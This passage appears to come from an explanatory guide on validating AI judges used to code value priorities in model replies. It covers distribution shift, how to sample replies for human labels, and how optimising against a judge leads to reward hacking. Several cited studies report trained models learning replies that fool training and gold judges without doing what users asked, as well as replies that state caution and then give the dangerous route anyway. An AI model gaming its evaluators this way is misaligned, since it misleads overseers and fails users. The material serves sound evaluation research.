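Suppose the twelve estimated net errors have a spread of 0.055. After removing the part due to chance, the spread of the leanings is √(0.055² − 0.022²), or about 0.05. If the judged shares have a spread of 0.07, the true spread is about √(0.07² − 0.05²), or 0.049. By the formula, the judge's ranking correlates with the true one at about 0.70, and about a quarter of the 66 pairs are in the wrong order. This estimate assumes that the leanings are unrelated to the true shares, and twelve models are too few to check that assumption well. The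 researcher could also use the same 2,400 labels to correct each model's share with PPI++ and leave models tied when the data can't separate them.

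## Does the validation still hold when the evaluated models or the prompts change?

Whether the validation still holds depends on how the new replies differ from those in the validation set, a change statisticians call distribution shift. If the new model differs only in how often it favours harm avoidance, the judge's sensitivity and specificity still apply, but its accuracy and kappa do not. If the new model writes in a different style, the judge's sensitivity and specificity may change too. If the new prompts raise conflicts that the coding guide doesn't cover, the coders first have to decide what the correct label is.

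### When only the share changes

In the running example, the judge had a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.75, and harm avoidance prevailed in 60% of model A's replies. The table shows how the same judge would do on models with other true shares if its error rates stayed the same:

| True share | Judged share | Accuracy | Kappa | Label 1 is correct | Label 0 is correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
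| 0.20 | 0.38 | 78% | 0.49 | 47% | 97% |
| 0.60 (model A) | 0.64 | 84% | 0.66 | 84% | 83% |
| 0.90 | 0.84 | 89% | 0.50 | 97% | 45% |

Youden's J is 0.65 in every row, but the other figures change. A label of 1 is usually right for model A, but it is wrong more often than right for a model that favours harm avoidance in only 20% of its replies.

For model A, 84% of the 1s and 17% of the 0s were really harm avoidance. A researcher who applied those figures to the first model would estimate its share as 0.38 × 0.84 + 0.62 × 0.17, or 42%, when the true share is 20%. The Rogan-Gladen correction allows for a change in the share and gives (0.38 − 0.25) / 0.65 = 0.20. Lee and colleagues simulated a true share of 50% and validation sets with shares from 25% to 75%, and found that this correction stayed unbiased while the method that gave 42% here did not.

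Medical tests work in much the same way. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* advises treating sensitivity and specificity as stable when a disease becomes rarer or more common, but notes that they can vary in practice. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* explains that a test developed for patients with a suspected disease typically has lower sensitivity and higher specificity when used to screen the public. One likely reason is that more of the cases found by screening are mild, and mild cases are easier to miss.

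Something similar could happen in value coding. A model that rarely favours harm avoidance may also do so more mildly, for example by suggesting that the hiker wait a day instead of refusing to give the route. If the judge misses more of these milder replies, its sensitivity falls along with the true share, so a researcher can't assume that only the share has changed.

### The same content in a different style

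Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, tested what style alone does to a judge. They took 100 replies, half of them harmful according to human labels, and had a language model rewrite each one as bullet points, as a news report and as a story. Fresh human labels matched the original ones for at least 99% of the replies in every style. Four safety judges then labelled all the versions. The story versions caused the most trouble:

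| Judge | Harmful replies missed (of 50) | Harmless replies flagged (of 50) | Judged share harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 6 → 18 | 11 → 7 | 55% → 39% |
| ShieldGemma | 25 → 35 | 5 → 2 | 30% → 17% |
| WildGuard | 1 → 6 | 6 → 3 | 55% → 47% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 2 → 1 | 6 → 9 | 54% → 58% |

The share of harmful replies that the HarmBench judge missed rose from 12% to 36%. Its accuracy fell by only eight points because it also flagged fewer harmless replies by mistake. Both changes lowered the share of replies it judged harmful, which fell by 16 points although the replies were just as harmful. A researcher comparing two models that differed only in this way would wrongly conclude that one was much safer.

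Bullet points made little difference to any of the judges. All four judges date from 2024, so these figures do not show how current judges would do, and Llama Guard 3's changes amount to only a few replies. A researcher can easily repeat the test with a newer judge by rewriting replies that people have already labelled and checking a sample to confirm that the labels still apply.

Judges also differ in the styles they favour. Soumik (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Bias Mitigation Strategies in LLM-as-a-Judge Pipelines*, gave five judges 50 pairs of answers in which one was a padded version of the other, nearly three times as long but with no new facts. Llama 3.3 70B chose the longer answer 44 percentage points more often than the shorter one, and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose it 40 points more often. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 chose the shorter answer more often, by 4 and 12 points respectively,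 though differences that small could be chance. If a new model writes longer replies, the effect on its score may therefore depend on which company's judge scores them.

Formatting had a larger effect than length. Four of the five judges strongly preferred answers with formatting such as headings and bullet points over plain prose with the same content. On a sample of 30 pairs, those four chose the formatted version 73% to 97% of the time, while two people chose it 57% of the time.

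Norman and colleagues tested the same five judges, among others, and found almost no correlation between an answer's relative length and the verdict. Their test used ordinary pairs of answers, which differ in much more than length. A judge's preference for longer answers may matter mainly when the answers are otherwise alike. This is a concern for value coding, where two models may make the same choice between values but explain it at different lengths. But both studies asked judges which answer was better, so neither measured errors in value codes.

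### Replies from newer models

Some researchers fine-tune a judge by training it further on examples of correct judgments. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, fine-tuned judges on replies from older models, such as Gemma 2 and Qwen 2, and tested them on replies from newer ones, such as Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5. The judges had to pick the correct answer from two attempts at a hard mathematics problem. Every judge did worse on the newer models' replies.

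Training the judges on newer replies consistently improved their accuracy on them, so the lower accuracy of judges trained on older replies can't be explained only by newer replies being harder to judge. Judges trained on newer replies also performed fairly well on older ones. All the judges did somewhat worse on questions they had not seen in training. These results apply less directly to most value studies, which use a general-purpose model with written instructions instead of a fine-tuned judge.

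Nagl and colleagues used a general-purpose model to judge German law exams, and its agreement with human graders also depended on who had written the solutions. The correlation was 0.76 on solutions written by people, with or without AI help, but 0.64 on those written by models. The researchers also tested whether the judge could replace a human grader, by comparing how close each came to the grade given by the person who wrote the exam question. The judge did well enough to replace three of the five graders on solutions written by people, but none on those written by models. Only 15 of the 45 solutions came from models, so the difference may be partly chance. Still, a researcher who plans to judge models should not rely on a validation set written by people.

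### Four judges and 6,642 human labels

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (March 2026), an audit of safety judges, provides the most detailed evidence on how a judge's accuracy varies between models and topics. The researchers sent 100 harmful requests to four open-weight models (Gemma 3 1B, Gemma 27B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 32B), often using methods designed to get past refusals. People rated 6,642 of the replies for harmfulness on a five-point scale, and the researchers compared these ratings with the verdicts of four safety judges from 2024.

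The researchers measured the judges' accuracy on 2,746 of the replies, half of them harmful, so guessing would be right half the time. On average, the judges did only slightly better than guessing. When the models received the requests without any special method, the HarmBench judge was right on 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's replies and 58% of Gemma 27B's. Chance could explain part of that gap, because each combination of model and method has only about 137 replies on average. Overall, replies from the smaller models were slightly harder to judge.

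Accuracy also varied between individual requests and between topics, which included cybercrime, harassment and misinformation. On some requests, the judges agreed almost unanimously but were usually wrong. When the researchers kept only the 41 requests that the judges handled best, average accuracy rose from below 60% to 70%.

These accuracy figures do not apply to all replies, because people labelled only the ones that another judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged as harmful. This saved work, since most attempts produced an obvious refusal or an irrelevant answer. But it also removed the easiest cases, and the only harmless replies left were ones StrongREJECT had wrongly flagged. Suppose StrongREJECT flags 5% of replies, and another judge is right on 99% of the unflagged replies but only half of the flagged ones, which is no better than chance. That judge would still be right on about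 97% of all replies.

The filter also meant that nobody labelled the replies StrongREJECT had rated safe, so the audit can't measure how many of them were harmful or how well the other judges would have done on them.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* reports that humans labeled 1,437 replies harmful (78%) and 5,205 harmless (22%), but the percentages are swapped, since 1,437 is 22% of 6,642. The counts are probably right, because the paper also reports that the number of replies falls with each step up the harmfulness scale. So humans labeled nearly four in five of the flagged replies in this sample harmless.

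The audit is therefore good reason to doubt these judges on borderline replies, but it does not show that their verdicts are close to random in general. In value coding, borderline replies matter most when a new model writes more of them than the old one did.

### Twenty-one judges on three benchmarks

A judge's agreement with humans can also change with the task. Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges on three benchmarks. MT-Bench contains experts' preferences between chatbot answers, JudgeBench mostly tests whether a judge can identify the correct answer, and RewardBench contains pairs of answers in which one is known to be better.

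| Benchmark | Agreement | Kappa | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 79–85% | 0.38–0.51 | 39 points |
| JudgeBench | 65–96% | 0.27–0.88 | 24 points |
| RewardBench | 83–96% | 0.62–0.90 | 10 points |

Much of the large gap between agreement and kappa on MT-Bench probably arises because the agreement figure leaves out the pairs that people called a tie, while kappa includes them. Dropping disputed replies raised the agreement figure in the running example in much the same way. Correcting for chance doesn't explain the whole gap, because with three equally common labels, 85% agreement would still give a kappa of about 0.78, far above any that the judges reached.

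Good agreement on general chat quality is weak evidence that a judge will code values well, because a judge's agreement can change a lot between benchmarks. By the published kappas, Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench, a drop of 15 places (the abstract gives the largest change as 14), while MiniMax M2.7 rose from 17th to fifth. Ranks exaggerate these changes, because the judges' kappas on MT-Bench are so close together that a small difference can move a judge several places. But Llama's kappa also fell, from 0.47 to 0.28, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's rose from 0.51 to 0.84.

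### Conflicts the coding guide does not cover

New prompts can also make the correct label unclear. Suppose the coding guide was written for requests for advice, and the new prompts let the model act for the user. The hiker asks it to book a mountain hut for the winter crossing. The model books the hut but also emails the hiker's emergency contact about the avalanche warning. The guide has no rule for labeling a response that does what the hiker wanted and then acts without consent to reduce the danger.

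If 15% of the new replies are like this, the share favouring harm avoidance can differ by 15 points depending on which rule the researchers adopt, even if the coders and the judge make no mistakes. The researchers have to add a rule to both the guide and the judge's instructions, because more labels under the old guide won't resolve the difference. They then have to measure agreement again, starting with agreement between the coders.

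*SciIntBench* (2026) tests whether models go along with research misconduct, using requests worded in five ways, one of them covert. Its judges agreed with each other on 96% of replies overall but on 92% of replies to the covert requests. Agreement among the three human coders, and between the coders and the judges, was also lowest on the covert requests. When human coders also disagree more with each other, a drop in a judge's agreement with them may mean that the replies have become harder to label, not that the judge has become worse.

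### A new version that refuses more politely

Suppose model A's developer releases a new version that is just as cautious as the old one but less blunt. The judge from the running example labels four kinds of reply, and its accuracy on each kind stays the same:

| Reply to the hiker | Correct label | Judge is right | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses outright | 1 | 98% | 50% | 20% |
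| Politely offers only the valley path | 1 | 50% | 10% | 40% |
| Gives the route with long warnings | 0 | 50% | 15% | 15% |
| Gives the route plainly | 0 | 90% | 25% | 25% |

Harm avoidance prevails in 60% of each version's replies. But the judge often mistakes a polite refusal for help, and more of the new version's replies are polite refusals, so the judge's sensitivity falls from 0.90 to 0.66. The judged share therefore falls from 64% to 50%, and a researcher might report that the new version is less cautious. Correcting with the old error rates moves the estimate further from the true 60%, since (0.496 − 0.25) / 0.65 gives a share of only 38%.

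Hedging can push the judged share the other way. If the new version refused as bluntly as the old one but added long warnings to 35% of its replies and gave the route plainly in 5%, the judged share would rise to 72%. If both changes happened together, the judged share would be 58%, close to the true 60%, but the judge would label only 62% of the replies correctly. A plausible percentage is therefore not evidence that the judge is still accurate.

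The accuracy figures in the table are invented, but these kinds of reply are likely to be hard to label. On the five-point scale in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, an indirect refusal that seems to engage with the request counts as harmless, while the next level up, partial compliance with heavy caveats, counts as harmful, even though the two can look very similar.

### Which claims need new human labels

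Without new labels, a claim about a new model is safe only if no plausible change in the judge's error rates could overturn it. If the judge labels 95% of replies as favouring harm avoidance, at least 45% of all replies must be mislabelled for harm avoidance to have lost overall. If the judge labels 62% that way, mislabelling 12% could be enough. Error rates can differ by that much between two models, as they did in Fiedler's biology test.

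| Claim | Human labels needed |
|---|---|
| Model A's share on the original prompts | No new ones |
| A new model puts harm avoidance first, with a judged share of 95% | None, unless the judge may now be close to guessing |
| A new model puts harm avoidance first, with a judged share of 62% | A random sample of its replies |
| The new version is more cautious than the old one | A random sample from each version |
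| Any claim about a kind of conflict the guide doesn't cover | A sample labelled under a revised guide |

There is more reason to doubt that the validation still holds if the developer trained the new model on the judge's scores, because that training can favour replies that the judge scores incorrectly.

Changing the judge takes less work than changing the evaluated model, because the researcher can calculate the new judge's error rates on replies that people have already labelled. The same check is useful even if the judge's name stays the same, because companies sometimes update their models without announcing it, as Norman and colleagues point out. The check can show that the judge has changed, but not how well it handles a new model's replies.

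*Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) recommends testing whether a correction still holds for each new model and applying it only if it passes. But with a small sample, a judge can pass by luck. Fifty human labels can reveal a serious problem, but if the judge is about 84% accurate, they leave the net error uncertain by about 11 percentage points either way, enough to reverse a modest lead.

### Drawing the sample

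The simplest way to choose replies for human labelling is to pick them at random from all the new model's replies before running the judge. Chen and colleagues state the formal condition that whether a reply gets a human label must not depend on how the human or the judge would label it. The coders should not see the judge's labels or know which model wrote each reply. Mixing in some replies they have already labelled also helps, because if the coders now label those differently, their standards have changed.

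Researchers can still make the sample cover every pair of values or type of prompt, since they know these before the judge runs. *SciIntBench* sampled 200 replies from each of its five kinds of wording and balanced them across models. If one kind of prompt makes up a larger share of the sample than of the full set, researchers have to weight the results to match the full set.

They should not use the judge's labels to choose replies. Labelling only the replies that the judge marked 1 can't reveal the harm avoidance replies it missed. Medical studies have a similar problem when they count people whose disease the test missed as healthy. In a simulation, *Estimates of sensitivity and specificity can be biased* found that this made a test's sensitivity look 12% to 14% too high.

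Taking equal numbers of 1s and 0s seems fairer but also goes wrong. Suppose the new model's true share is 20%, the judge still has its original error rates, and people label 100 replies of each kind:

| | Humans: 1 | Humans: 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: 1 | 47 | 53 |
| Judge: 0 | 3 | 97 |

From this table, sensitivity appears to be 47/50, or 0.94, and specificity 97/150, or 0.65, when the real values are 0.90 and 0.75. With the table's values, the Rogan-Gladen correction turns the judged share of 38% into about 5%.

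Weighting can correct the estimate from a sample like this if people labelled a random selection of both the judge's 1s and its 0s. The judge gave label 1 to 38% of all the replies and label 0 to the other 62%. People gave label 1 to 47% of the 1s they checked and 3% of the 0s, so the estimated share of all replies that people would label 1 is 0.38 × 0.47 + 0.62 × 0.03, or about 20%.

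## Why can a well-correlated judge mislead once models are optimised against it?

A judge's correlation with human coders holds for one population of replies, and optimisation produces a different one. Optimising against a judge means selecting replies, or training a model, for high scores from that judge. When a model's style changes for other reasons, the judge may or may not misjudge the new replies, but optimisation favours every kind of reply that the judge overrates, including kinds too rare to appear in a validation set.

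The simplest way to optimise against a judge is best-of-n selection, in which a model writes n replies to a prompt and a program keeps the one the judge scores highest. Reinforcement learning has a similar effect, because each training step makes high-scoring replies more likely.

### When selection only exaggerates

Suppose a judge and human coders both score replies for how strongly they favour harm avoidance, with each set of scores rescaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the scores are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.9, both follow bell curves, and the average human score rises in a straight line with the judge's score at every level. A reply that the judge puts 3 standard deviations above average would be about 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 above average by the human scores, give or take about 0.4. When replies are selected for high judge scores, those scores overstate how strongly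 the replies favour harm avoidance by about a tenth, but a higher judge score still means a higher human score on average.

The correlation falls among the selected replies, to 0.65 in the judge's top 10% and 0.48 among those scoring more than 3 standard deviations above the mean. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, proved that when the scores are jointly normal, this correlation approaches zero as the selection threshold rises, even though the human score keeps rising. They call this the benign form of Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A low correlation among heavily selected replies is therefore not evidence that selection has done harm.

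### One reply in 10,000

Now suppose that one reply in every 10,000 scores 6 standard deviations above average with the judge and 3 below average with humans. The correlation falls from 0.900 to 0.896. A random validation set of 500 replies has about a 5% chance of containing such a reply. If it does, the correlation in that set would be about 0.83, which most researchers would still accept. They would need about 30,000 human-labelled replies for a 95% chance of finding one such reply.

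Selection finds these replies much more easily. A batch of 10,000 contains at least one about 63% of the time, and it then almost always has the highest judge score. The table gives the average human score of the judge's favourite:

| Replies to choose from | Chance that the favourite is a rare reply | Human score if there were no rare replies | Human score with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 2.3 | 2.2 |
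| 1,000 | 10% | 2.9 | 2.4 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 3.5 | −0.6 |
| 100,000 | over 99% | 3.9 | −3.0 |

A researcher who used the judge to pick the top-scoring reply from 100, and then from 1,000, would see the human score improve and might reasonably try more. With 10,000 replies, the one the judge scores highest is on average worse than one picked at random.

### Stating one priority and acting on another

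In value coding, the rare reply could be one that states the priority the judge looks for but acts on the other. Asked for the winter route, a model might write that the hiker's safety comes first, describe the avalanche danger at length, and then give the full route "for reference". Human coders who consider what the hiker can now do would say that the model prioritised autonomy. A judge that relies on stated reasons might give the reply one of its highest scores for harm avoidance.

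Few models unprompted write replies that sound cautious but withhold nothing, so a validation set would probably contain no examples. But training a model to score well on harm avoidance while still satisfying users rewards such replies, because they earn credit for caution and still give users what they asked for. Che and Wu's instruction to ignore caveats and stated intentions should help, if the judge follows it on replies that training has shaped to look cautious.

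A judge that scores each criterion correctly can still create the same problem through the way it adds up the points. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) studied training on checklists of weighted criteria and found that models made up for missing a critical criterion by meeting several easy ones. On a harm avoidance checklist, a model could earn more points for naming the danger, expressing concern and suggesting a guide than it lost for giving the route. The paper's remedy is to group the criteria so that certain ones must be met together.

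### Where the highest scores come from

Whether selection only exaggerates or does harm depends on which replies get the very highest scores. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) treats best-of-n as a contest between the top-scoring right answer and the top-scoring wrong one. The paper studies problems with checkable answers, but "right" could equally mean that a reply really favours harm avoidance.

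Going from one candidate to two helps if the judge scores a right reply above a wrong one more than half the time. This is the kind of accuracy that validation measures. With many candidates, the outcome depends instead on which group's scores reach higher. If right replies score higher on average but the scores of wrong replies are more spread out, selection helps at first and later does harm. For scores that follow bell curves, Yano and colleagues give a rough turning point:

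n* = exp[(difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²)]

Suppose two judges both score right replies 1.5 points higher than wrong ones on average, and their scores for right replies have a standard deviation of 1. The turning point is about 90 candidates for a judge whose scores for wrong replies have a standard deviation of 1.5, and about 66 million for one whose standard deviation is 1.25. Yet the two look almost equally good in validation, since they score a right reply above a wrong one 80% and 83% of the time, respectively. The formula is crude for small numbers of candidates (comparing the expected top scores directly gives about 900 in the first case, if half the replies are right), but the difference between the judges is far larger than that error.

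*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the same rise and fall in the true score for best-of-n and related methods. It shows that the score has a single peak, which makes the best stopping point easier to find. Finding that point still requires some measure of the true score, which in value coding means human labels.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the effect of raising the score threshold without limit depends on how often the measure makes extreme errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the score as the true value plus an error. If the error is independent of the true value and extreme errors are very rare, as with a bell curve, selecting for higher scores keeps raising the true value. If the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are much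 more common, a very high score nearly always comes from a large error, so the selected replies are no better on average than random ones.

Developers usually penalise a model during training for moving away from its starting point, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Kwa and colleagues proved that this penalty does not rule out the heavy-tailed failure, because a model can raise its average score a great deal by giving a few extreme replies slightly more often. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) showed that a stricter penalty, based on the Rényi divergence, limits how far errors can inflate the score.

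The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested seemed to have light tails, which is mildly reassuring, but they also say that errors in practice are probably not independent of the true value. Dependence makes the one-in-10,000 example harmful instead of merely useless, because the judge's largest errors fall on replies that humans score low. Majka and El-Mhamdi give an example with heavy-tailed, dependent errors in which selection drives the true value down to its minimum.

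A scale from 0 to 6 limits the size of an AI judge's errors, but this gives only partial protection. With labels of 0 and 1, best-of-n eventually chooses at random among the replies labelled 1. In the running example, 84% of those really favour harm avoidance, and choosing from more replies doesn't change that. Training doesn't guarantee that share, because a model that wrote only replies wrongly labelled 1 would also get a perfect score.

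### Why accuracy does not predict the result of training

Accuracy counts all replies equally, while optimisation depends mostly on the ones with the highest scores. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, worked out how much damage errors do in different parts of the range. Two extreme judges based on their set-up show how misleading accuracy can be:

| Judge | Pairs of replies in the right order | True rank of its favourite |
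|---|---|---|
| Ranks everything correctly but reverses the top 10% | 99% | 90th percentile |
| Ranks the top 10% correctly but reverses everything else | 19% | The best reply |

Accuracy also doesn't measure how far apart the scores are. Training works by comparing scores, so a model learns slowly if a judge scores every likely reply between 80.0 and 80.1, even in perfect order. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for this reason, a perfectly accurate reward model can improve a model more slowly than a very inaccurate one. The same reward model may also give widely spaced scores to one model's replies and nearly identical scores to another's, so no single figure can describe how well it will work in training.

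In experiments, a reward model's accuracy has been a weak guide to the quality of the models trained with it. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, found that reward models of similar accuracy could produce models of quite different quality. In *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (2024), the best models came from moderately accurate reward models. But Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, found that models in training fooled more accurate judges less thoroughly, though accuracy did not clearly predict how soon the judges were fooled.

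In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) multiply how often a model already produces a kind of bad reply by how often the judge wrongly accepts it. This product, which they call exposure, was a much better predictor of which weakness a model would exploit first than the judge's overall accuracy was.

For example, suppose a model opens with a safety statement and then gives the full route once in 10,000 replies, and the judge always labels this as harm avoidance. That produces 0.1 undeserved rewards per 1,000 replies. If the model surrounds the route with long warnings once in 100 replies, and this fools the judge 30% of the time, it produces 3 undeserved rewards per 1,000. Training would probably exploit the warnings first, even though they fool the judge less often. Lyu and colleagues studied mathematics answers, so we don't yet know whether the rule holds for value coding,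 but a researcher could calculate the same product of frequency and error rate from a few hundred labelled replies of each kind.

### How much improvement a correlation guarantees

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives a formal account of when optimisation is safe. Here, the base policy is the model before optimisation, and the true reward is the human score. The judge's score is a proxy for the true reward if the two have a correlation r above zero on the base policy's replies. Reward hacking occurs when a model optimised for the proxy has a lower average true reward than the base policy.

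By this definition, the jointly normal example is not reward hacking, because the human score still rises, though by less than one would expect from the judge's score. The one-in-10,000 example is reward hacking once the judge picks from 10,000 replies. Laidlaw and colleagues also give a traffic-control example. Average speed is a good proxy for short journeys when people drive normally, but a program trained to maximise average speed made its cars block the on-ramps, so motorway traffic flowed freely while other drivers waited indefinitely.

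Their main theorem gives a minimum for the true gain, with gains measured in standard deviations under the base policy:

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [judge's gain − √((1 − r²) × D)]

D is the chi-squared divergence, which measures how far the optimised model has moved from the base policy. Each reply's probability under the optimised model is divided by its probability under the base policy. D is the average of that ratio over the optimised model's replies, minus one. The theorem applies only if the base policy could have written every reply the optimised model writes.

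For best-of-n, D is (n − 1)² / (2n − 1). If the judge's scores follow a bell curve, the guarantee comes to:

| Replies to choose from | Judge's gain | Guaranteed true gain, r = 0.90 | Guaranteed true gain, r = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.71 | 0.23 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 0.11 | None |
| 100 | 2.51 | None | None |

The guarantee holds up to just under 60 replies when the correlation is 0.90, and up to about 15 when it is 0.75. Beyond that, the human score may keep rising or collapse, and we cannot tell which from the correlation.

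Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train a model to do well under the worst true reward that is consistent with the correlation. Their bound is:

true gain ≥ r × judge's gain − √(1 − r²) × √(D − judge's gain²)

For ten replies and a correlation of 0.90, this raises the guarantee from 0.71 to 0.78. But both bounds reach zero at the same number of replies. The new bound is the exact worst case, so the correlation alone cannot extend the guarantee to more replies.

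The theorem supports penalising distance from the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues trained a language model on a small reward model's scores and treated a larger reward model's scores as the true ones. The true score fell from 16.4 to 9.2 without a penalty and rose to 16.9 with the best penalty. The theorem also requires the correlation to be measured on the base policy's own replies. A correlation pooled over ten other models, like the pooled correlations in most value studies, cannot simply replace it.

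### Three degrees of exposure

A researcher who only measures value priorities may never optimise a model, but the developer may already have optimised the one being evaluated. How much this matters depends on how closely that optimisation involved the researcher's judge.

The problem is most serious when the developer trained the model using this judge's scores, either as the reward or to choose training examples. Validating the judge on the earlier model's replies then gives little evidence of its accuracy on the new model's. Even a judged share of 95% is no longer reliable evidence that harm avoidance comes first, because training may have made the kind of reply that the judge mislabels much more common. The judge's scores can keep rising while this happens. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), models reached very high scores from the judges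 used to train them while a stronger judge scored them lower and lower.

Training on a similar judge, or on the same written principles, is harder to notice. The researcher's judge may come from another company and have played no part in training, yet make the same mistakes as the training judge. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), a weak judge wrongly credited about seven times as many criteria as a strong one, but the mix of mistakes was nearly identical. Both gave credit for half-met criteria and treated things a reply only implied as if it had stated them. A model that learns to exploit one such judge will probably also get somewhat inflated scores from the other.

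Shared principles can mislead even judges that apply them correctly. Mahmoud and colleagues found that, after a model was trained with the strong judge, leading models preferred its replies when they graded with the checklist but the original model's when they graded without it. The same could happen in a value study if a developer trains a model on its published principles and a researcher gives those principles to the judge.

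The mildest way to optimise against a judge is to use its scores to choose among prompts or checkpoints, which are saved versions of a model from partway through training. Suppose a developer wants a cautious model and picks, from ten checkpoints, the one with the highest share of responses judged cautious. If the true shares and the judge's net errors both have a standard deviation of two points, the winner will appear about 4.4 points above the average checkpoint, but only about 2.2 of those points will be real. With only ten options, the developer is unlikely to hit a one-in-10,000 flaw in the judge.

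That reassurance no longer holds if the checkpoints come from training on the same judge. In all four main training runs by Mahmoud and colleagues, the training judge's score peaked at or near the last checkpoint. When the training judge was the weak one, a panel of stronger judges gave its highest scores to checkpoints from around the middle of training, so a developer who trusted the training judge would have kept a worse model.

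### How to tell which applies

The most direct evidence is the developer's own record of which judge supplied the reward, what instructions it had, whether its scores filtered the training data, and how many checkpoints or prompts the developer compared. Outside researchers rarely have all of this. They can look for signs in the judge's net error if they can label replies from before and after the optimisation:

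| Exposure | What the labels would show |
|---|---|
| Training on this judge | Its net error grows during training, while unrelated judges with different instructions stay close to the human labels |
| Training on a similar judge or the same principles | Several judges drift from the human labels together, or only those that use the principles do |
| Choosing checkpoints or prompts by the score | The net error is larger for the chosen option than for the rejected ones, and part of it disappears on new prompts |

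These signs can overlap. If every judge drifts, for example, the developer may have trained on the researcher's judge, and the other judges may share its weaknesses. The human labels still show how wrong the judge now is, whatever the cause. If the judge is about 84% accurate, labelling about 120 random replies from each version would measure a change in its net error to within ten percentage points.

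Researchers can measure the damage with a random sample, but the sample may not reveal the source. To find it, they can compare the optimised model's top-scoring replies with the base model's replies to the same prompts. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, similarly locate errors in a reward by comparing an optimised program's behaviour with that of a trusted reference. In their simulated tasks, correcting the reward in only a few situations could be enough to restore good behaviour. A judge of value priorities might likewise need only one new instruction, such as how to label a reply that promises caution and then gives the route.

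## What happens to validated judges in training experiments?

In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton showed that when a model trains for long enough against a learned reward model, the reward model's score keeps rising while the true score peaks and then falls. Researchers have since found similar failures with LLM judges, including judges that had done well in validation before training.

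Most of the experiments follow the same design. Researchers train a model with one judge's scores as the reward, and at intervals they also score its replies with a gold judge, a stronger judge whose scores are treated as correct and aren't used in the reward. If the training judge's score rises while the gold judge's score falls, the model is probably learning to get higher scores from the training judge without writing better replies.

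### Similar agreement, opposite results

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* tested whether a judge's agreement with a gold judge predicts how well that judge works in training. The gold judge, gpt-oss-120b, scored about 164,000 replies from 0 to 9 for general quality. The researchers then fine-tuned smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce those scores. Some of these models gave a score immediately, while others reasoned in writing first.

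The researchers measured agreement on 738 other examples with Krippendorff's alpha. Like kappa, it corrects for chance, but it also treats a near miss as a smaller error than a wide one. Each judge then supplied the reward for training models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. The table shows five of the judges:

| Training judge | Alpha with the gold judge | Trained models' results with the gold judge |
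|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 0.88 | Poor by the end |
| 14B, no reasoning, with a checklist for each prompt | 0.90 | Poor by the end |
| 4B, reasoning, trained only on the gold judge's scores | 0.85 | Poor by the end |
| 4B, reasoning, also trained on the gold judge's reasoning | 0.86 | Strong by the end |
| 8B, reasoning, also trained on the gold judge's reasoning | 0.89 | Strong by the end |

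The judge with the highest agreement produced models that did badly, and two 4B judges whose agreement differed by less than 0.01 produced opposite results. The training judges' scores didn't reveal the difference either, because most models eventually scored close to the maximum of 9 with the judge that trained them. Among judges without reasoning, larger ones delayed the failure but did not prevent it. A penalty for moving away from the starting model did not prevent it either.

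The 738 examples came from the same collection as the judges' training data. They could show how well each judge scored ordinary replies, but none of the replies came from a model trained against that judge.

### Replies that fooled the gold judge too

The two judges in the last rows of the table seemed to have worked until the researchers read the trained models' replies. A Llama 3.1 8B model trained on the 4B judge had learned to write replies that did not do what the user asked but misled the judge into giving them high scores. The researchers inspected about 100 replies and found that the model did this consistently. The replies also misled the gold judge, even after the researchers had repeatedly rewritten its instructions to guard against them.

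The same model did well on Arena-Hard, a public benchmark with different prompts and a different judge. That judge, GPT-4.1, compares each reply with one from a baseline model. The model scored 89.6% on creative writing, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%, but only 39.1% on the benchmark's hard prompts. Another Llama model, trained with a judge that compared pairs of replies, scored 90.8% and 86.2% on the two parts. Among the published scores, only OpenAI's o3 did better. Models trained from the other two starting points did worse on the benchmark.

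The training judge had been trained on the gold judge's reasoning, which could explain why both overrated the same replies. GPT-4.1 had no such connection. A researcher who relied on the training judge, the gold judge and the creative writing benchmark would have had three good results for a model that was not answering its users, a problem that reading a few replies would have exposed.

### Maths with a judge as the only reward

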